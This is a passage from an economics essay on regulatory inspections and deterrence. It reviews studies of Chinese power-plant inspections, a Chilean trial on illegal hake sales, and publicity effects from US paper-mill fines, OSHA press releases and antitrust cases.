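Studies of whole cities disagree about whether the air stayed cleaner. Wu and Hu (2019), in *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, tested whether the air quality index, which combines several pollutants, changed abruptly when the inspectors arrived. They found a short-lived improvement, mainly in particles and carbon monoxide rather than sulphur dioxide. Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021), in *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, also found a temporary improvement, which they attributed to intense action by local governments during the inspection month.

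Lin, Long and Yi (2021), in *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using data from 291 cities. They found lower levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and particles, but higher levels of ozone. From these results and an in-depth interview, they argued that the inspections had permanently improved routine enforcement. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, used daily data from 285 cities. In the first 30 days after the inspectors left, sulphur dioxide and coarse particles were slightly higher than their model predicted for cities without an inspection. Both were lower than predicted for the next eleven months. The other four pollutants showed no steady improvement.

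Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A citywide index includes road dust and car exhaust, which scrubbers don't affect, so it can miss a return to higher emissions at power plants. It also covers small factories that officials may have closed permanently, which would keep the air cleaner even if every power plant returned to its earlier emissions.

The comparison group is a bigger problem for claims about lasting effects. No uninspected provinces were left after September 2017, but the data of Feng and colleagues run to April 2019, so some of their later estimates compare cities that had all been inspected. Sulphur dioxide was also falling across China between 2015 and 2018, which Karplus and Wu attribute to stricter emission standards. If the provinces inspected early also adopted those standards sooner, the resulting difference would look like an effect of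 the inspections in a long comparison.

The timing is also odd, because deterrence should be strongest just after the inspectors leave, yet the effect was absent in the first month and appeared in the second. Feng and colleagues suggest that firms first rushed to make up lost production and then adopted cleaner methods. Company accounts provide some support for this. Dong, Huang and Li, in *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance* (2025), found that heavily polluting listed companies increased their environmental investment after the first round, compared with other listed companies. The increase was smaller where officials and businesses had close ties. But companies don't always use the equipment they buy, as the scrubbers show. The evidence that power plants relapsed is stronger than the evidence that cities improved permanently, though both could be true.

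### Preparation and blanket shutdowns

Provincial governments learned the details of an inspection at most six weeks in advance, according to officials and plant operators whom Karplus and Wu interviewed in two provinces. Most of those interviewed had heard only a few days before. Average sulphur dioxide in the targeted cities began to fall during those six weeks, so some inspectors arrived after the cleanup had begun.

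Local officials could also protect themselves by shutting down polluters wholesale, whether or not each firm was breaking the rules. This cuts pollution quickly but is too expensive to continue, so the pollution is almost certain to return. The central government has tried to stop this practice. Gao Jing (高敬, 2026), in *第三轮第七批中央生态环保督察启动*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes instructions for the batch of inspections that began in October 2026. The instructions forbid emergency stoppages to satisfy inspectors and warn that the teams will punish officials who order them. According to the report, the teams at two ministries would stay for a month, and three teams looking for pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys would stay for about two weeks. Ten years after the first inspections, the authorities evidently still expected shutdowns and still published roughly when the teams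 would leave.

### What happened when the inspectors came back

In 2018, teams returned to check on progress, which the government called "looking back". A second full round ran from 2019 to 2022, and a third began in November 2023. By August 2026, inspectors had covered every province three times, according to Xinhua's *中央生态环境保护督察已实现三轮全覆盖督察* (2026).

A plant that expects repeat inspections has more reason to invest in permanent improvements, but it may also learn that a month of good behaviour is enough. Wu found that the repeat inspections had less effect than the first ones, and thinks that plants had come to take the campaign less seriously. *Evaluating the impact of central environmental protection inspection on air pollution* also reports a weaker effect for the "looking back" visits. However, stricter national standards had reduced pollution in the meantime, so there may have been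 less to cut.

Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, argue that repeated campaigns do keep working between visits. They used confidential ministry data on industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the inspections, firms that contributed more to a city's industrial output broke emission standards more often than other firms. This gap disappeared afterwards, which they attribute to the threat of further campaigns. But the gap could have closed without any fall in total violations. Most of the data also come from before managers could have known that the inspections would become regular.

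The second round covered six state-owned companies that answer to the central government, according to China Daily's *Inspection safeguards environment* (2022). This change directly addresses the problem of rank. Wu found that such direct attention may make the effect last longer at plants that outrank the city.

Inspectors' own reports from the third round are less encouraging. Hou and Yuan (2025), in *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management*, describe a visit to Wuhai, a coal and coking city in Inner Mongolia. Inspectors found that the city had illegally added more than 2.2 million tonnes of coking capacity since 2021, even though the second round had covered every province by 2022. The authorities had penalised the city's coking companies 64 times since 2022, and one of them ten times. The companies must have known that they were being checked. The penalties were probably too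 small, so breaking the rules was profitable even when the companies expected to be caught.

During the May and June 2026 batch of inspections, the public filed 34,896 complaints in about a month, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *第三轮第六批中央生态环境保护督察全面完成督察进驻阶段工作* (2026). The ministry also says inspectors confirmed cases of perfunctory compliance and fraud. As with the extra arrests in Philadelphia, neither fact shows whether the inspections deter anyone.

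### Did the plants deceive the inspectors?

A plant can mislead an inspector by falsifying its meter readings. The best evidence that Chinese plants did so comes from before the central inspections. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants dropped from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas and to 50 in "key regions", mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from the plants' chimney meters with NASA satellite measurements, which plant managers could not alter. They used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres, so that the satellite would mostly detect that plant's emissions.

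| Area | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most areas | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | None detectable |

The table gives ordinary percentages; in log points, the fall in the key regions' chimney readings was 51%. If satellite and chimney readings had been related there as they were elsewhere, the satellite should have measured a fall of about 28%. The satellite estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall that large. But the number of monthly observations implies that only about seven of the 35 plants were in key regions, so a few unusual plants could account for the result.

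Other evidence points to falsification. Some plants had gaps in their data, averaging 19 days, during which they reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. After these gaps, their reported compliance improved substantially in the key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. The penalty for falsifying data had also been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so plants that could not meet the new standard had a reason to falsify. Karplus and colleagues mention an alternative explanation, that plants moved production to boilers without meters, but this would also have misled anyone who relied on the readings.

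None of this shows that plants falsified readings for the central inspectors, and the fall that Karplus and Wu found does not depend on chimney meters. But the risk of falsified readings matters for any plan to replace visits with data. The research network J-PAL lists a trial with 297 firms in which researchers give inspectors firms' hourly emissions data to see whether this affects pollution and which firms they inspect. If the worst offenders also falsify their readings, such data could steer inspectors away from them.

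A temporary cleanup is a different sort of deception, because the air is cleaner while the scrubber runs and every reading taken during the inspection can be true. The plant conceals how it operates for the rest of the year, so an inspector who takes the month as typical will be wrong about the other eleven. The plant may also be misreporting in the ordinary sense. Plants with scrubbers are entitled to a higher price for their electricity, and Karplus and Wu say it is unclear whether anyone verifies that the scrubbers are running. A plant that collects the higher price all year but runs its scrubber only for inspectors is charging for a service it doesn't provide the rest of the time.

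The cleanup is also revealing, as the tills in Milan were, because a plant that can cut its pollution within weeks using equipment it already owns could have done so earlier. Inspectors on site were badly placed to notice this, since some plants had started cleaning up before the inspectors arrived. An official in Beijing could have seen it by comparing the nearest station's readings from two months before the visit with those taken during it.

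## Illegal fish sales in Chilean markets

A fish vendor can satisfy an inspector without giving up any sales by keeping banned fish in a cooler behind the stall, whereas a Chinese power plant that ran its scrubber for inspectors did pollute less for a month. In September 2015, researchers in Chile randomly assigned inspections to street markets and sent undercover shoppers to find out what vendors were still selling.

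Chile bans catching, landing, transporting and selling common hake every September, when the fish breeds (La Región Hoy, *Sernapesca lanzó veda de la merluza común y llama a la comunidad*, 2024). Poorer Chileans eat more hake than any other fish. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, struggles to police the boats, which go out at night from hundreds of villages, so it chose to inspect the outdoor markets where most consumers buy their hake. Vendors move between these markets in fixed groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays, so a vendor who expects an inspector on Tuesday can sell her hake on Wednesday instead.

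### How the trial worked

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied 106 circuits in the five regions that land 98% of Chile's hake, excluding the city of Santiago. They assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. At each visit, two inspectors searched every fish stall in the market. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors already knew about the ban, but Sernapesca had enforced it less regularly in earlier years.

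The researchers varied the inspections in two ways. Some circuits had a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, while others had a schedule whose weekdays changed from week to week. Separately, some circuits were due one visit a week and others at least two. The inspectors followed the timetable without knowing that it was part of a study.

Sernapesca also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, some of them served by inspected markets. It posted about 20,000 letters, of which at least 13,000 arrived, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Only nine circuits received neither inspections nor any of the campaign. In the main results, places that received a lighter version of the campaign are counted as having received none, so some people in the comparison group also saw flyers.

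To measure sales, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, who looked like ordinary customers and did not know which markets were due for inspection. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. They made 906 stall visits, starting in the first days of September, before most inspections. Their record of sales did not depend on what inspectors could find.

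The shoppers found that vendors got round the ban in two ways. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been caught in August. The excuse was plausible because, according to Towers in *Hake Fishing Ban to Come into Force*, many traders stock up before the ban and keep frozen hake. Selling frozen hake in September was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Most of the "frozen" fish was probably fresh. Stalls without freezers were at least as likely to offer it as stalls with them, it became more common later in the month, and many vendors told the shoppers that it was fresh.

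### What the inspections achieved

Before the inspections began, about 43% of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake. Inspections alone reduced the share of stalls openly selling it fresh by 17.8 percentage points relative to those markets, and the campaign alone reduced it by 13.3 points. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the effect of inspections shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. The campaign's effect barely changed, at 13.1 points, though it was also just short of significance at the 5% level. Vendors exposed only to the campaign did not hide or freeze any hake, presumably because they had no reason to conceal it from customers.

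The schedule seems to have mattered more than the number of visits. The table gives the effect of each kind of inspection on the share of stalls offering hake in any form, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. It groups the same circuits twice, by schedule and by frequency.

| Type of inspection | Circuits | Average visits actually made | Change in stalls offering any hake (percentage points) | 95% interval |
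|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | −6 | −22 to +10 |
| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | −19 | −38 to −1 |
| High frequency | 34 | 4.1 | −7 | −26 to +12 |
| Low frequency | 49 | 1.4 | −16 | −34 to +1 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between high and low frequency is not (p = 0.28). The inspectors made far fewer visits than planned, and 31% of the circuits assigned to inspections had none on record. The estimates therefore measure the effect of assigning a circuit to inspections, which is probably smaller than the effect of inspecting it.

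The estimated effect of 13 points may also be too large, because the markets differed at the start. In the first week, markets assigned to inspections alone were about 9 points more likely than the comparison markets to have hake. Afterwards they were about 4 points less likely to have it, and the estimate adds these two gaps together. If the early gap arose by chance from which stalls the shoppers visited first, it would have closed without any inspections, and the true effect would be closer to 4 points.

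Fishermen's reports are some evidence that sales really fell. In villages that were not near an inspected circuit, 31% of fishermen said they had earned less in September 2015 than a year earlier. The share was 24 percentage points higher in villages near at least one inspected circuit. But the researchers asked almost a year later, and they asked about earnings from all fish.

### Moving sales to other days and markets

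Predictable inspections may have been less effective because vendors learned the timetable and sold hake when the inspectors were elsewhere. Among circuits with the same number of visits, each additional market that inspectors covered was associated with a further fall of 9 points in hake sales in the second half of the month. Vendors in inspected markets were also more likely to close their stalls late in the month, especially if they had several other markets to sell in.

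Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also compared weekdays within the same circuit. In circuits with more than two markets, sales on weekdays that inspectors never visited rose by 29 points relative to the visited weekdays between the first and second halves of September. Hake had initially been about 30 points less common on the unvisited days, so the two were roughly level by the second half. Vendors may have moved their sales to the unvisited days, but the gap would also have closed if inspections had only reduced sales on the visited days. Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience, so these comparisons are not randomised, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak call them only suggestive.

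Vendors also need several inspection visits to learn the timetable. Predictable circuits in the low-frequency group averaged 1.3 visits that month, too few to reveal a pattern. If vendors did exploit the schedule, most of those who did must have been in the 19 predictable circuits with frequent inspections.

### A model of fear and skill

Vendors who move sales to a safer day still rely on their estimate of the inspection rate, but hiding the fish lowers the chance that an inspection leads to a fine. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a vendor who updates her perceived risk with each visit, using the same Beta distribution as for the shopkeeper earlier, and who also gets better at avoiding fines.

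Let *v* be her gain from selling hake, *F* the fine, *p* her perceived risk of an inspection, *c* the cost of hiding the fish and *g* the probability that hiding it saves her from a fine when an inspector comes. She can do three things:

- Sell openly, with an expected profit of *v* − *pF*.
- Sell from hiding, with an expected profit of *v* − *c* − *p*(1 − *g*)*F*.
- Sell no hake, with a profit of zero.

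Hiding costs *c* and saves an average of *pgF* in fines, so it is better than selling openly when *p* is above *c*/(*Fg*). It is better than not selling when *p* is below (*v* − *c*)/(*F*(1 − *g*)). If *g* is less than *c*/*v*, no value of *p* satisfies both conditions, so hiding is never the best option.

Suppose, as in the shopkeeper example, that the gain is 100 and the fine is 500. Hiding the fish reduces the gain by 20 because fewer customers notice it. A vendor who can't hide it well is deterred once her perceived risk exceeds 20%. A practised vendor, who escapes half the fines, sells hidden fish when her perceived risk is between 8% (20/250) and 32% (80/250).

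| Chance that hiding prevents a fine (*g*) | Sells openly below | Sells from hiding between | Stops selling above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 20% | Never | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 13% and 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% and 32% | 32% |
| 70% | 6% | 6% and 53% | 53% |

Suppose a sweep raises everyone's perceived risk of inspection from 10% to 31%, as three visits in a row did for the shopkeeper. The unskilled vendor stops selling hidden hake, but the practised vendor carries on because she still expects to make about 3 a day from it. If the unskilled vendor then notices that inspectors never open the coolers, she may start selling again even though her perceived risk of inspection is still 31%.

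This kind of decay also lasts longer than decay in perceived risk. After 37 quiet days, the practised vendor's estimate is back to 8% and she can display her fish again, but she still knows how to hide it. To stop her, the next sweep will have to raise her estimate above 32%, up from 20% for the first. Similar skill could be one reason repeat inspections in China had less effect than the first ones.

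A larger fine would help, because doubling it halves every percentage in the table except the values of *g*. The practised vendor would then stop at 16%, so the same sweep would deter her. Chilean law allowed a larger fine, and the $200 charged in the trial was close to the minimum. Subpesca's *Veda Reproductiva de Merluza Común* (2010) gives the range for selling banned fish as 3 to 300 monthly tax units, an inflation-linked amount.

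In the model, a vendor who hides her fish has a *p*(1 − *g*) chance of a fine on a given day. An extra visit raises both *p*, which increases that chance, and *g*, which reduces it. Frequent inspections can therefore do worse than infrequent ones for a while. In the simulation by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, they do worse between about the twelfth and twenty-fourth periods and better later, when vendors have little left to learn. The simulated vendors receive around 15 visits at high frequency and 9 at low frequency, and learn little about hiding from the first five. The real circuits received averages of only 4.1 and 1.4, so the simulation is a poor guide to whether frequent inspections backfired in Chile.

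### Did vendors learn from the inspections?

Once the inspections had begun, the shoppers found that 7.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hake they kept hidden. In comparison markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one, no vendor did either of these things. Both practices were rare at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of them. After a fourth visit, almost every vendor still selling hake did.

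That share would rise even if no vendors started hiding their sales, because open sellers who gave up hake would drop out of the calculation. But hidden and "frozen" sales also became more common as a share of all stalls, so some vendors must have changed how they sold. Their incentive to do so grew, as hake cost 40% more in the fourth week than in the first.

It is harder to tell whether the visits taught vendors how to hide their fish. In the model, a vendor who has always been good at hiding sells openly while her perceived risk is below 8% and starts hiding her fish when a sweep raises it above that level, without becoming any more skilled. A few vendors in the comparison markets were already selling "frozen" hake in the first week and stopped when few inspectors came. They evidently knew the trick before the trial and used it only while they were worried.

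The comparison of inspection frequencies is a better test of whether vendors learned to evade inspections. If they had nothing to learn, more frequent visits would raise their perceived risk and should reduce total sales or leave them unchanged. In the weekly data, the two groups started out alike, but by the end of September the vendors inspected more often were selling more hake, which fits the learning model. VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a summary of an interview with Mobarak, presents less frequent inspection as a way to increase compliance. But over the whole period, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time if inspection frequency had no effect. The trial therefore gives good evidence that vendors evaded inspections and much weaker evidence that more frequent inspections made them better at it.

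An earlier version of *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2019) took the idea from the economist Deniz Okat, who had argued in 2016 that auditing less often can deter more fraud, because each audit gives cheats a chance to study the method. The idea was therefore not invented to fit these data. But the 2019 version had only an informal framework, and the researchers had not registered their tests of learning in advance. They could have chosen the later formal model partly because it matched what they had already seen.

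Overall hake sales kept falling during the month, in the comparison markets as well. Additional visits were associated with lower sales, though each mattered less than the one before. The effect faded in that the difference from other markets shrank, whereas around Chinese power plants pollution rose again.

Word of the inspections also spread. In comparison markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or "froze" their hake. Some may have seen an inspector themselves, because Sernapesca made a few visits to comparison markets by mistake. The rest had probably heard about the inspections from other vendors. A sweep can therefore increase evasion in nearby markets without reducing sales there.

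### Why inspectors' own counts mislead

Inspectors recorded hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, while the mystery shoppers found it at 26% of stalls over the month. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the shoppers also went to markets without inspections and started earlier, but vendors hiding hake from inspectors probably accounts for part of the gap. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suspect that inspectors also under-reported some of their work.

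Suppose that 40 of 100 vendors sell hake openly before a sweep, that 30 sell it from hiding at the end, and that inspectors miss half of those 30. Inspectors would find 40 offenders at first and 15 later. They would report a fall of more than 60%, although violations had fallen by only 25%. If the vendors then got better at hiding, the inspectors' count would keep falling while sales stayed the same or rose, and the sweep would wrongly appear to be growing more effective.

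Official tallies of violations are hard to interpret. After one September ban, La Región Hoy reported that Sernapesca had made more than 5,000 checks and found four violations, which its director took as a sign of high compliance. Compliance may well have been high, but inspectors could also have found so few violations because vendors had learned to hide their fish.

Mystery shoppers could not record how much hake a stall sold, because doing so would have aroused suspicion. They could also miss sales entirely, since a nervous vendor might sell hidden fish only to regular customers. If vendors in inspected markets were warier of strangers, the shoppers missed more sales there and the trial overstates how much the inspections reduced illegal sales.

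### The cost of inspections and leaflets

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimated what Sernapesca spent for each hake that went unsold, assuming that a stall offering hake had 25 a day. Low-frequency inspections cost $4.13 per fish, unpredictable ones $4.51 and the information campaign $4.98. Predictable inspections cost $13.11 per fish and high-frequency ones $17.79. Unpredictable inspections were cost-effective even though keeping inspectors on call raised their cost by about 10%.

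The gap between $4.13 and $4.98 means little, because the 95% interval for unpredictable inspections allows a cost per fish anywhere from about $2.30 to more than $100. The figure for the campaign may also be too high, because it divides the cost of all the letters, flyers and posters by only the fish saved in the most heavily covered places. None of the figures includes the value of leaving a hake in the sea to breed, so they cannot show whether either policy was worth its cost.

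Sernapesca could repeat the campaign without having to outwit the vendors, because it lowered *v* by reducing demand, and vendors couldn't win back lost customers by hiding the fish. Its effect may also outlast the ban. Six months later, shoppers in campaign areas reported buying hake less often, though the difference was too imprecise to rule out chance. The government expanded the campaign for the 2016 ban and used similar ones for three other species.

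Sernapesca kept inspecting markets during the campaign. El Maule Informa describes the agency's director and inspectors from three agencies handing out campaign material while checking the origin of the products on sale. In the trial, circuits with both inspections and the campaign did about as well as those with inspections alone.

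## Publicised penalties and the firms that hear of them

In Chile, some vendors near the inspected markets started hiding their hake, though few had seen an inspector themselves. Economists have studied similar indirect effects when an authority punishes one firm and others hear about it. The most detailed evidence comes from American paper mills and workplaces, and related studies cover bread prices and company accounts.

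News of a penalty can deter other firms in two ways. The shopkeeper in the earlier example cheats because she puts the risk of an inspection at 10%, below her threshold of 20%. A neighbour's fine might lead her to raise that estimate above the threshold. Or she might read about the fine and realise that she would lose customers if the same were published about her, which lowers her threshold, as stigma does. If the threshold falls below 10%, she stops cheating even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

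Her estimate of the risk should drop again as she sees that no inspectors are coming, but her fear of exposure can last as long as she expects newspapers to report such cases.

### A fine on another paper mill

Large American paper mills must report their water pollution to a regulator every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used these reports to follow 217 mills from 1990 to 1996. They recorded whether each discharge pipe broke its limits for two pollutants, suspended solids and organic matter that uses up the oxygen in a river. Regulators issued only 24 fines between 1988 and 1996, averaging $48,000, although the mills committed 423 violations.

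Shimshack and Ward estimated that after the regulator fined any mill in a state, the probability of a violation at mills there fell by about 64% in the first year and by about 27% in the second. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others, so nearly all of the effect came from what mills learned about the regulator from the fine.

The second-year effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Shimshack and Ward did not report a test of whether it was smaller than the first-year effect, but their standard errors suggest that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. The effect therefore probably did fade, though the estimates are yearly and stop after two years, so they cannot show how quickly. Shimshack and Ward had expected some fading, because mills that think the regulator's policy may be changing should give more weight to recent cases.

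Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the effect, even though regulators issue fines after violations. Unusual spells of violations lasted no more than about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation, so such a spell would normally have ended before the fine. The small number of fines is a bigger problem. Only eight of the 23 regulators issued any, and the main analysis treats mills in the same state as separate evidence even though they all heard about the same fine. A simpler analysis of state averages, which doesn't count mills separately, also found a large effect.

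Formal warnings had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. This fits the idea that mills were judging the risk of a fine, because a warning shows that the regulator noticed a violation and chose not to fine the mill.

### Cleaner water or less honest reports?

Shimshack and Ward counted violations that the mills themselves reported. A fine on a neighbour gives a mill a reason to pollute less, but also to hide its violations, as the Chilean vendors hid their fish. If mills had reported every violation before a fine and concealed 40% of their violations afterwards, a 40% fall in actual violations would have appeared in the data as the 64% fall.

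Mills had reasons to report honestly. Employees who falsify a report can go to prison, whereas the company pays the fine for pollution. Shimshack and Ward also reasoned that if mills normally under-reported, their reported pollution should rise during inspections, because they would be honest while an inspector was present. They found no significant rise, either in general or in the year after a fine.

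The check for an effect in the year after a fine had little chance of finding one. Judging by the published summary figures, about a tenth of the observations came from places with a fine in the previous year, and an inspector was present in about 12% of those. Roughly 400 of the 32,953 observations therefore met both conditions, and one would expect about two violations among them.

Inspectors also had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers beforehand, and the law prohibited purely random visits. A mill could have reduced its pollution for the inspection, as the Chinese power plants did, and then reported truthfully. Shimshack and Ward acknowledge that their check would miss this. The 64% figure is therefore good evidence that mills reacted to the news, but it may overstate how much they cut pollution.

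### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), the best study of publicity, uses violations counted by inspectors. It concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules in about half of the American states. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA did not announce the rule, so firms could learn of it only through the resulting news.

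The cutoff allowed Johnson to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A firm with penalties of $41,000 is much like one with penalties of $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km of these firms. Workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near a firm just below it. The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, or 73% of the average.

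The effect is smaller over wider areas, as the table shows. Each radius includes the workplaces in the rows above it, and the intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Distance from the publicised firm | Fewer violations per inspection | Share of the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% | 19% to over 100% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 37% | 2% to 71% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% | 12% to 62% |
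| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% | 8% to 52% |

The 73% estimate has attracted the most attention, but it is very imprecise. The 50 km estimate is based on 40 times as many inspections and is probably a better guide to the effect of a press release. In a 2017 draft, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance.

Johnson tested directly whether the effect faded among workplaces within 5 km of a penalised firm. Those near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.42 fewer violations in the first six months, 0.70 fewer in the next six, 0.37 fewer in the second year and 0.50 fewer in the third. These figures show no sign of a decline, but each has a standard error of about 0.25, so the effect could have halved without being detectable in these data. The inspection data also end in December 2013, so only firms that OSHA penalised by the end of 2010 have a full three years of follow-up.

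Inspectors' counts of violations don't rely on self-reporting, but they cover only workplaces that OSHA inspects, often after an accident or a complaint. If a press release makes the most dangerous workplaces safer, they have fewer accidents and drop out of the data. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by about 43%, compared with 45% for all inspections, though the 43% estimate was only weakly distinguishable from zero.

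Injuries would be a more direct measure of safety, but employers supply most of the figures. David Michaels, who led OSHA from 2009 to 2017, cited in congressional testimony an official estimate that the national survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. He drew on studies that compared employers' logs with insurance claims and hospital visits. Johnson instead counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, events that are harder to hide. In the 2017 draft, these inspections were 47% less common near firms just above the cutoff, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

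### How many inspections does a press release replace?

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) gives the main figures behind this estimate. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspects about 311 workplaces in the same sector within 50 km and finds 30% fewer violations there. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by up to 48%. The calculation is 311 × 0.30/0.48, which gives 194 rather than 210 because these figures are rounded.

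The 95% interval for 50 km gives a wide range, from about 50 to 340 inspections. Using the earlier study's lowest estimate for an inspection, 28%, would raise the central figure to 333. The 2017 draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 km, gave a figure of "at least 40".

The comparison also favours press releases, because it counts a release's effect on the neighbours but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If ordinary inspections also affect the neighbours, one release replaces fewer inspections. OSHA also has to inspect workplaces to find the violations it publicises, and only about 1% of its inspections lead to a penalty large enough for a release. The result strongly supports publicising the penalties that OSHA already imposes, but offers little support for cutting inspections.

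### Fear of inspectors or fear of exposure

Fines alone give most American employers little reason to worry. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, and the average OSHA inspection leads to penalties of about $4,600. The expected fine is therefore under $50 a year, and a press release that doubled the perceived risk would add less than $50. Either employers greatly overestimate the risk or they fear something other than the fine.

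Johnson thinks employers fear their workers' reaction. Workers who read that an employer is unsafe may leave, demand higher pay or refuse to take a job there, and they can press their demands more effectively where unions are strong. A press release reduced violations within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection in counties with high union membership and had no detectable effect in counties with low membership. The effect was also larger in states where workers can't decline to pay union dues than in states where they can.

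This is the best evidence that firms are protecting their reputations, but a higher perceived risk of inspection could produce the same pattern. About a fifth of OSHA's inspections follow a complaint. If union members are quicker to complain after reading about a dangerous workplace nearby, their employers have good reason to expect an inspector. Strongly unionised areas also differ from others in their industries and politics.

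Johnson also compared the publicised firms with firms just below the cutoff. Managers in both groups already knew that OSHA had inspected and fined them, so any further improvement at the publicised firms should come from the publicity. The publicised firms had fewer violations at later inspections, but the difference shrank by more than half and was no longer significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

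A third test examined whether employers had used the news to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing. Violations of the rules mentioned in the press release fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other rules. The draft treated a similar result as evidence against this kind of learning. But the rules in the press release accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so their violations fell by 25% and the rest by 15%. Employers may have paid somewhat more attention to what they had read, although the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

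The lack of fading is weaker evidence for reputation than it seems. An employer who expects an inspection once in 50 years learns almost nothing from three years without one, so a mistaken fear of inspectors could also last. Paper mills had much better information because they reported violations every month, and regulators let most pass without a fine. This may be why deterrence faded among the mills but not visibly among OSHA's employers.

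Ending the publicity would be a better test, because employers who feared exposure should relax once newspapers stop reporting such cases. According to Safety+Health, the first Trump administration dropped the press-release policy, but Johnson's data end several years earlier. Edwin Foulke, who led OSHA before the policy began, told the magazine that publicity about a large fine might have a short-term effect but he did not necessarily see a long-term one. Johnson's three years of data give some reason to doubt his view.

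### Price-fixing and misleading accounts

Publicity can also make getting caught more expensive, because it helps victims sue. Under American antitrust law, customers of a price-fixing cartel can claim three times what it overcharged them. In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, Block, Nold and Sidak (1978) studied how this threat affected the price of bread.

Block and colleagues model a cartel that chooses how far to raise its price above cost. If *d* is the probability of detection and the cartel must pay back three times its profit when caught, its expected profit is (1 − 3*d*) times the profit from the higher price. If *d* is the same at every price, the cartel charges the full monopoly price when *d* is below one-third and does not raise its price when *d* is higher. They argue that *d* rises with the price, because customers are more likely to complain. The cartel then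 expects the most profit from a price between cost and the monopoly price.

Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and *d* increases in proportion to the markup, reaching 20% at the monopoly price. The most profitable markup is then about 60% of a monopolist's. If the authorities double the chance of detection at every price, this share drops to 36%. Unlike the shopkeeper, who either cheats or doesn't, a cartel can respond to news of a prosecution by cheating less.

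Block and colleagues compared bread prices with ingredient costs in 20 American cities from 1965 to 1976, so their results did not depend on what bakers admitted. Markups fell after Department of Justice prosecutions, including in neighbouring cities, but the effect seemed to depend on the threat of class actions, in which many customers sue together. Bakers who heard of a case therefore seem to have considered the damages they might have to pay as well as the chance of detection. The economist Craig Newmark later disputed the findings. Block and colleagues' model covers a single pricing decision, so it does not predict how quickly a cartel would raise its price again.

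Private lawsuits also matter for company accounts. Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, found that firms reported lower discretionary accruals after another firm in their industry faced a shareholder class action or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Discretionary accruals are the part of profit that depends on managers' judgement rather than on cash received. The sample included 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions, according to *Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*, a summary by the law firm Stoll Berne. Class actions alone generally had a stronger effect than SEC actions alone.

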